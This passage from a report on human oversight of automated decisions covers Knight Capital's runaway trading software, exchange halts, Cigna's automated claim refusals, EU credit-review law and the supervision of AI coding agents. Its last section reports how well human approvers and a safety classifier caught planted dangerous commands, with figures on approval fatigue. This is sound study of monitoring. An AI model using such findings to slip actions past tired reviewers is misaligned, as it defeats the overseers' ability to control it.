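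The first signs of trouble were emails that an internal system began sending to staff at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. It sent 97 before the opening, each mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. They would not have counted as alarms in a refinery, because nobody had the job of responding to them.

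When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending child orders for parents that were already full. From 212 parent orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. The average rate of loss was

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute.

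The actual loss probably didn't build up evenly, since it also depended on the prices at which Knight could close these positions. Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%.

### Noticing the problem without knowing what to stop

At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't tell where these came from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

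The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed that limit in less than a second. Exceeding the limit didn't block any orders, because Knight hadn't connected it to a control that could do so.

The technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing a recent change is often a sensible response to a software fault, but here it left the old code on every server, so new orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on those seven as well.

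Staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market without first finding the fault, just as the operators at Milford Haven could have shut down the cracker without finding the closed valve. This would have delayed customers' orders and left Knight with the shares it had already bought, but it would have prevented further trades. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

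People were therefore out of the loop for each trade, but could have been on the loop for the malfunction. Assuming the loss grew steadily, Knight would still have lost about $51 million if staff had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, while an automatic cut-off after ten seconds would have limited the loss to $1.7 million.

### Limits that block orders automatically

Knight was already subject to a rule that required such automatic controls. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule requires controls designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule.

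The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, often called RTS 6, lists the controls in more detail. The table compares the main types, with an estimate of what each would have done at Knight.

| Control | What it blocks | Probable effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders too far from the market price | None: Knight had a 9.5% collar, but it didn't cover the 212 orders |
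| Maximum order size or value | Any single order that is too large | None, if each child order was an ordinary size |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | Stops the fault if the limit is close to normal activity |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that has repeated too many times | Stops the fault after a set number of repeats |
| Running total of child orders | Child orders that add up to more than the parent | Stops the fault once the parent is full |
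| Exposure cap for the whole firm | Orders that would put too much of the firm's money at risk | Stops the fault at the cap |

The running total is the most precise of these because it detects the actual mistake, but it only works for mistakes of that kind. An exposure cap works whatever the cause, but the firm may lose money before trading reaches the cap. At its average rate, Knight's software would have reached a $50 million cap and stopped after about 20 seconds. A lower cap would stop trading sooner but might block legitimate trades on a busy day.

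Under the EU rules, once an execution throttle has automatically disabled a trading system, the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. That person can take as long as necessary.

Limits are less useful if a trader in a hurry can override them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's financial regulators, distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A soft block warns the trader as an order approaches a limit, and ESMA recommends that the trader should have to take an active step to override it, such as re-entering the order. This puts the trader in the loop for unusual orders. A hard block works more like an interlock, because the trader can't override it, even with a colleague's consent. Changing its settings requires a review involving the risk and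 compliance departments.

### Who can use the kill switch

A firm also needs a way to stop trading when its automatic limits fail. RTS 6 requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The regulation doesn't assign this switch to a particular job, but compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be able at all times to contact someone who does. The firm must also have a policy for its use.

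Two groups must monitor the trading in real time: the trader in charge of the algorithm, and a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader. The second group is useful because traders may be reluctant to stop their own strategies. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of an event. At Knight's average rate, the software would have made about 7,400 trades in that time.

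Access through a colleague is slower than direct access. If a compliance officer had needed two minutes to reach the right person by phone, Knight would have lost about $20 million more at its average rate.

The market access rule makes the broker as a whole responsible. The requirements the SEC describes in the Knight case include automatic limits, regular reviews and an annual certificate from the chief executive, but not a kill switch or a rule about who must be able to use one.

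According to ESMA (2017), the EU's kill switch rule doesn't oblige firms to connect all their systems to one button, so someone may have to choose which system to stop, which Knight's staff couldn't do. RTS 6 partly solves this problem by requiring firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order.

Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and it doesn't by itself stop a faulty program from sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires a way to shut down the algorithm or the whole trading system without causing disorder in the market.

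### The five-second pause on 6 May 2010

When many firms' programs react to one another, an exchange may have to stop trading for everyone, as happened in the flash crash two years before the Knight failure. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash together, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their findings.

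At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when markets were already unsettled, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

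The program sold faster when trading volume rose, on the assumption that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose software was passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program's faster selling pushed the price down further. The E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes and then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

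At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) explains that the pause begins if the next trade would move the price by more than six index points; this one would have moved it by 6.5. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't carry out any trades. Prices wavered for about five seconds after trading resumed, then began to rise. By 3:06 p.m. they were almost back to where they had been at 2:32.

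Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, and software probably made most of the changes to orders during the pause. The pause gave people time mainly by interrupting the fall, which left them minutes to decide whether to buy. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with leading to the recovery. The timing supports this, but the company has an interest in the conclusion, and low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose, so the recovery didn't depend on someone turning the program off.

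Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, meant to give people time to think. When prices moved too far, their software stopped trading, and traders and risk managers checked whether the prices were real, how much the firm had at stake and whether the exchanges might cancel trades. Some firms went back to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could keep up with only a few of their usual stocks.

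Each firm protected itself by stopping, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. A few trades took place at a penny a share, and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades priced at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels. Stopping can be a safe state for one trading firm and still harm the market, much as Waymo's stationary cars held up traffic in San Francisco.

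None of the existing market-wide halts had taken effect, because prices hadn't fallen far enough. The SEC and the exchanges therefore introduced a trial system that paused trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

The main objection to trading halts is that they may cause the panic they are supposed to prevent. Suppose trading stops for 15 minutes when an index has fallen by 7%, and the index is now down 6.5%. A fund that needs cash today might have sold its shares gradually over the next hour, but now it may sell everything immediately in case trading stops. If enough funds do the same, they push the index down to 7% and trigger the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

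Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, used a theoretical model to show that trading halts can increase price swings because traders act too early. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar result with a newer model, in which prices become much more volatile as a halt approaches. They reported that market data support the model's predictions. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found that Chinese index futures became more likely to fall in price when a market-wide halt was imminent.

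Other studies found no such rush. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading became slower and less aggressive as prices approached the threshold, whether or not the exchange had disclosed the threshold. Traders who expect a pause may prefer to wait for it.

The best recent test of market-wide halts came in March 2020, when all US share trading stopped for 15 minutes on four occasions amid fear of Covid-19. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that just after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But it also found that the halts increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and concluded that they helped to stabilise the market. According to Global Trading, the World Federation of Exchanges also found that conditions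 generally improved after the halts and saw no sign of a magnet effect. The federation's result deserves more caution because its members operate the halts.

Market-wide circuit breakers had worse results in China in January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that trading halts on two days failed to calm the market, delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility. Individual investors dominate trading there, which may be one reason for the difference.

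These results are hard to compare because bad news can look like a magnet effect. Prices near a threshold have usually fallen for a reason, and that reason may push them down further with or without a halt. Conditions may also improve after a halt only because the worst of the panic is over. The evidence supports halts in some markets but doesn't show that every halt helps. A halt's design probably matters too. A trader loses little by missing five seconds, so a very short pause gives less reason to rush. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, suggests basing halts on volatility instead of a fixed price level, which would weaken the magnet effect.

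None of this counts against limits inside a firm, because a faulty program like Power Peg doesn't trade faster as it approaches an exposure cap. Traders may try to get around a limit, for instance by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, but ESMA expects hard blocks to prevent that.

### Regulators' findings in 2025 and 2026

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed ten firms that trade by algorithm with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm.

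The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff didn't understand how they worked. Some firms' lists of algorithms left out who could operate them, which someone would need to know in an emergency. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too few market scenarios. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

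The FCA found that all ten firms had adequate controls, but it relied largely on the firms' own assessments and documents, along with data requests and meetings. Knight had also assessed itself and concluded that it complied with the market access rule. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. When another system lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on test data, Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

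ESMA's briefing draws on a 2024 review that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices differed and weren't always robust. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of child orders as well as each order, specifically to prevent loops like the one at Knight, although the briefing isn't binding. It also says that if an algorithm has set an order's price, timing or quantity, the rules on algorithmic trading apply even when a trader authorises each order.

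Some firms now use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA wants firms to account for the full range of possible signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model could add up to a major change that nobody has tested. For example, if each of 20 adjustments increased a model's typical order by 2%, that order would end up almost 50% larger.

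The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify AI trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. Trading firms still have to apply the same automatic limits to orders from AI. These limits can work even when nobody understands why a model is selling, but each firm's limits cover only its own orders. If several firms' models sold in response to the same news, the market could fall sharply although every order was within its limit, and the exchange would be responsible for pausing trading.

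## Loans, benefits and insurance: decisions with no physical deadline

An insurer can take a week to decide on a medical bill without anything overheating or crashing. The same is true of a bank considering a loan or a welfare office checking a claim. The time for human review therefore depends mainly on how many cases arrive and how many reviewers the organisation is willing to pay for:

average time per case = number of reviewers × working time of each ÷ number of cases.

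If four welfare officers share 1,200 claims a week and each has 30 hours to review them, they can spend six minutes on each claim. If the office buys software that recommends decisions and then halves its staff, the two remaining officers can spend three minutes on each.

Risk matrices would put a person in the loop for many of these decisions, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without a home or medical treatment. There is usually time for a person to review the decision, but an organisation can meet this requirement and still give its reviewers almost no time for each case.

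### Cigna: an average of 1.2 seconds per case

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, checks some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the billed procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the refusal.

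The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It based this on internal company documents and interviews with former staff, who said the medical directors didn't see patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

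The medical director is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because a refusal needs the director's signature. Nobody is in the loop for the automatic payments. This division is sensible because a mistaken payment costs the insurer a small sum, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient with the bill. But requiring a signature protects the patient only if the director has time to find a mistake.

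At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take doctors 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. In an ordinary refusal, a nurse screens the claim before a doctor reviews it, which former executives told ProPublica can cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, Cigna had found it less expensive to pay the bill than to refuse it this way.

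A company presentation shows that in 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the patient's file. Cigna added the test to the PxDx list after estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. The saving depended on quick review, because a review costing $200 would have used up more than the $135 saved.

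Cigna disputes this account in a statement on its website. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it pays 94% of the claims automatically. It also says the check takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that patients who saw an in-network doctor should not receive a bill. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna also said that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

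The 94% figure is compatible with 300,000 refusals. If the other 6% of claims were all refused, PxDx would have handled about five million claims in those two months. A high rate of automatic payment doesn't show how carefully doctors check the remaining claims. A limit of 50 claims per batch doesn't guarantee them enough time either, because at 1.2 seconds per claim they would finish a full batch in one minute.

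Cigna's better argument is that comparing two codes needs little medical judgement, so a long review would be wasteful. That may be right for a missing or mistyped code, but then the doctor's signature adds little, and patients whose plans promised them a doctor's decision have reason to object.

### The lawsuit over the doctor's signature

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let them continue with claims that Cigna breached its duty to its health plan members and broke California's unfair competition law. The judge also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that it didn't use the system on their insurance claims and they had produced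 nothing to contradict it.

The plans stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this condition. The judge thought the wording clearly rules out a process in which an algorithm decides and a doctor only "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

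At that stage the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so this was not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed two months later, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

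### Who reviews a consumer loan in Germany

Reviewers at German banks seem to have much more freedom. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues studied consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

A bank's software combines the applicant's income, spending and account history with a score from a credit agency, usually Schufa. It then shows staff a traffic light. Green means they should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, and the case goes to a risk analyst.

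| Person | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Front-desk adviser | The applicant, the application and the traffic light | Can correct the entries, or start a manual process if the form doesn't fit the case |
| Risk analyst | The financial data and additional criteria | Can approve or refuse the loan largely independently of the software |
| Bank management | The bank's policy, costs and legal duties | Sets the rules that the software follows |
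| Online applicant without an adviser | The form | Can change only their own entries |

Some interviewees described cases that the software could not handle. In one, a man had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment was enough to live on until then, but the software treated him as having no income. A person who understood the situation could approve the loan.

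The yellow light might not have helped him, because it sends uncertain cases to an analyst, and someone with no income may look like a clear refusal. He needed an adviser who noticed that the form had left out the important fact. An online applicant may have no adviser, and Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants responsible for explaining unusual circumstances on a form that has no space for them.

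Discretion can also hurt an applicant. One adviser described colleagues who refused a sound customer because the bank had once lost money on another business in the same sector. The software would have used only the customer's figures.

The bank's incentives affect how people use their discretion. An analyst whose bonus depends on loan volume may take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Staff who fear punishment for a wrong decision may follow the software even when they doubt it, because nobody is likely to blame them for agreeing with it. Some interviewees also misunderstood the software, calling it AI although managers explained that it followed fixed rules.

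The study is good evidence of how lenders organise review, but not of whether the review works. It doesn't report how often analysts disagreed with the software, how long they took or whether their loans performed better. People whose job is to approve loans also have a reason to describe human judgement as essential.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and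 contest the decision.

The word "solely" could let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 prevent this by requiring meaningful oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

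The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the lender and the agency might both avoid explaining the refusal, because the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say it made no decision.

Züger and colleagues take the judgment to mean that a process is still automated if a person merely accepts its recommendation. The case was about a score that one company sold to another, so applying the judgment to an employee who reviews the output of their own company's software goes a little further than the court did, but the reasoning fits both situations. At a German bank, an adviser who rejects every red-light application is drawing strongly on the software, while an analyst who reassesses a yellow-light application may not be.

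### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for *high-risk* AI. This category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide whether they qualify for public benefits, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Under Article 14, the developer has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

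- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

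Neither article sets a minimum time for each case. Nuclear regulators can set a 30-minute minimum because the physics of a reactor limits how long an accident takes, while reviewing a loan application could reasonably take two minutes or two hours. But without a minimum, a company can train its reviewers well, give them the power to override the software, and then assign them more cases than they can read. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

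These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer by amending the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they will now apply to systems in sensitive areas such as credit and benefits from 2 December 2027, and that the other high-risk duties follow in August 2028. The human oversight duties themselves stay the same. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament's research service updated in October, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought the EU time.

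Until then, Article 22 is the main protection for people refused a loan or benefit by a computer. It will remain important afterwards because it covers any automated processing of personal data, while the AI Act generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The German traffic-light systems may therefore fall outside the Act.

### Whether reviewers improve decisions

A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes, but can also spoil decisions that were right. If all errors do equal harm, review reduces the total only when

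share wrong before review × share of errors corrected > share right before review × share of right decisions spoiled.

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors but also changes 4% of the 950 right decisions. That removes 25 errors and adds 38, so 63 decisions are now wrong. If the same reviewer saw only 100 uncertain cases, 30 of them wrong, they would correct 15 errors and introduce about three, leaving about 18 wrong. This is a good reason to send only uncertain cases to a reviewer, although errors in the software's high-confidence decisions then go unreviewed.

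In an experiment at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, reviewers made decisions worse. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova, describes how 292 students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers made the two estimates almost identical and told the students that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

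When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model over the person. When they could adjust it, that share rose by seven percentage points, and students were more confident in their predictions. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall, although the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant for the model's estimates alone.

The students were also less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust one with a large error, they tended to change it by less. A reviewer who is supposed to catch the worst mistakes needs to adjust those estimates more often and by more.

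These students had no special expertise in predicting test scores, and apparently no information beyond the profile and the estimate. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had similarly little information, because its display showed only the computer's conclusion. A loan officer who can telephone the applicant can learn more. The result therefore applies most directly to reviewers who have little information beyond what the software uses, as former employees said was true of the doctors at Cigna.

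Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong suggestion, even when they can examine the evidence themselves. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment published in the journal *Radiology*. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

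Both experiments gave people a recommendation before they had formed their own view. A bank or welfare office could ask reviewers to record a provisional decision first, at least for a sample of cases. This would take longer, but it would show how often reviewers changed their minds to agree with the software.

### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms and argues that such policies can do more harm than having none. He cites research suggesting that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies still make the algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected, and the blame for errors falls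 on front-line employees instead of the agency or the company that sold the tool.

He would require the agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the proposal.

Cigna is a private company, but its case supports part of this argument. A former executive who helped conceive the program told ProPublica that staff thought it might be in a legal grey zone, and that the company's lawyers had approved it. Software that refused claims without a doctor would have been much harder to defend under laws and plans that require a medical decision. A doctor's signature made the system look compliant whether or not it protected patients.

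The main reply to Green is that his evidence counts only against bad oversight. Reviewers who have time, independent information and the authority to disagree may well catch errors. The EDPS takes roughly this position, counting oversight as effective only if it has a real positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. It also wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as automated by default.

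Oversight can fail because the overseers lack authority, a problem that is easy to overlook. In 2020, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to adjust grades after the pandemic closed schools. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS. More time would not have made the group an effective safeguard.

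The reply is plausible, but it doesn't refute Green unless someone shows that the better conditions exist and make a difference. An organisation could test this by adding files with known errors to its reviewers' ordinary caseload, without telling them which ones. If a lender plants 100 wrong refusals and its reviewers correct 15, it should not describe review as a safeguard, however much authority the reviewers have. The lender should also count how many right decisions they changed. Nuclear plant owners must pass a comparable test on a simulator before relying on a new operator action, and there is no technical reason a bank or welfare office could not do the same.

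### Appeal instead of approval

An organisation can also let decisions take effect and review only those that people contest. This makes much better use of reviewers' time. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, or 15,000 appeals from 300,000 refusals. Doctors could spend 20 minutes on each appeal in 5,000 hours, a fifth of the time needed to spend five minutes on every refusal. Patients who appeal can also supply information that the software lacked.

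Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test in 2021. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then went to an external reviewer, who read his medical record and, seven months after the test, found it justified. The appeal succeeded only once it reached someone independent, and it took more effort than most people would make for $350.

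Patients appeal few refusals, which limits how many errors appeals can correct. Suppose 10% of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. If patients appealed 5% of those 30,000 refusals and won every time, 28,500 wrong refusals would remain. Patients with a strong case may appeal more often than others, but even if they appealed 20% of the wrong refusals, 24,000 would remain.

For the same reason, the success rate of appeals is a poor measure of how often the software is wrong. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna that its high rate of successful appeals suggested patients were paying for care the company should have covered. That rate is a good reason to investigate, but people who appeal are not typical, so only a random check of uncontested refusals would show how many were wrong.

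People also need to know why a decision went against them. Someone who learns only that their score was too low can't tell whether the lender used a wrong address or someone else's debt. In a 2025 judgment that Züger and colleagues cite, the EU's Court of Justice required companies to explain, in terms the person can understand, which personal data they used in an automated decision and how they used it.

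Some harms can't be undone by the time an appeal succeeds. An insurer can repay a medical bill, but if a bank takes two months to reverse a loan refusal, the seller may have sold the house to someone else. Suppose a welfare office wrongly stops a tenant's benefit of €900 a month, the landlord can begin eviction after two missed payments, and an appeal takes three months. The office can repay the full €2,700, but the tenant may already be losing the home because eviction could begin before the appeal was decided.

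The office could prevent this by giving 30 days' notice and continuing to pay anyone who objects until an official has reviewed the case. The official could then stop the decision before it took effect. The office would pay some people who were not entitled to the money. If 200 people objected and each review took three months, the payments would total €540,000, some of which the office could recover from those who lost.

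Continued payment doesn't help someone waiting for approval of urgent treatment, because no payments have started. A wrong refusal may harm such a patient within days, so a doctor with access to the medical record should decide before a refusal takes effect. Software can approve clear cases immediately. PxDx also approves some claims automatically and requires a doctor for refusals, but this helps patients only if the doctor has time to disagree.

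## AI agents: approving and interrupting long chains of actions

An AI *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running programs, changing files or sending messages. The model chooses an action (a *tool call*), other software carries it out, and the model uses the outcome to choose the next one. This continues until the agent finishes the job or asks for help, or until someone stops it. People who review loans or insurance claims judge one decision at a time, but an agent makes many small decisions on the way to a result, and any of them can do harm before there is a result to review.

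Suppose that an online shop tells an agent to remove duplicate customer accounts. The agent searches the database, writes a program to find duplicates, tests it, deletes the accounts and emails the customers. The shop's manager could step in at four points:

| When | What the manager does | Where the manager is |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Approves or rejects its plan | In the loop for the plan, but not for each step |
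| Before an action | Approves every tool call, or only some, such as deletions | In the loop for those actions |
| While it works | Watches and presses "stop" if something looks wrong | On the loop for actions that leave enough time to stop them |
| Afterwards | Checks the log or the accounts | Out of the loop, unless the changes wait for this check |

Approving a plan takes only one decision, but the plan may not mention that the agent will treat two people at the same address as duplicates. If the manager approves each action instead, they see the exact command, though perhaps not why the agent chose it. If they only watch, they have little time to intervene. When the agent acts every 5 seconds and the manager needs 15 seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and press "stop", the agent completes about three more actions first.

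Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can still count as approval. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting a coding agent at 10 p.m. and finding three proposed code changes after it stopped at 5 a.m. If the changes take effect only once he accepts them, he is in the loop for each one, even though he was asleep when the agent wrote them. But he was out of the loop for any action that took effect immediately, such as sending a message.

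### How people supervise a coding agent

Some of the most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

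Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but most interruptions may have little to do with safety. Users most often stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions), and in another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

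Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it. It can stop this way even when the user isn't watching, but this helps only if the model recognises that it is unsure.

The same study examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications from limited information. Even at 0.8%, an agent that acts every 5 seconds would take almost six irreversible actions an hour. People were involved in 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks, but only 67% in the most complex ones.

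### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time.

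A high approval rate doesn't prove reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. A user may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They then gave the same commands to an automatic *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow an action. The published totals imply the following results:

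| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised its rate only to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

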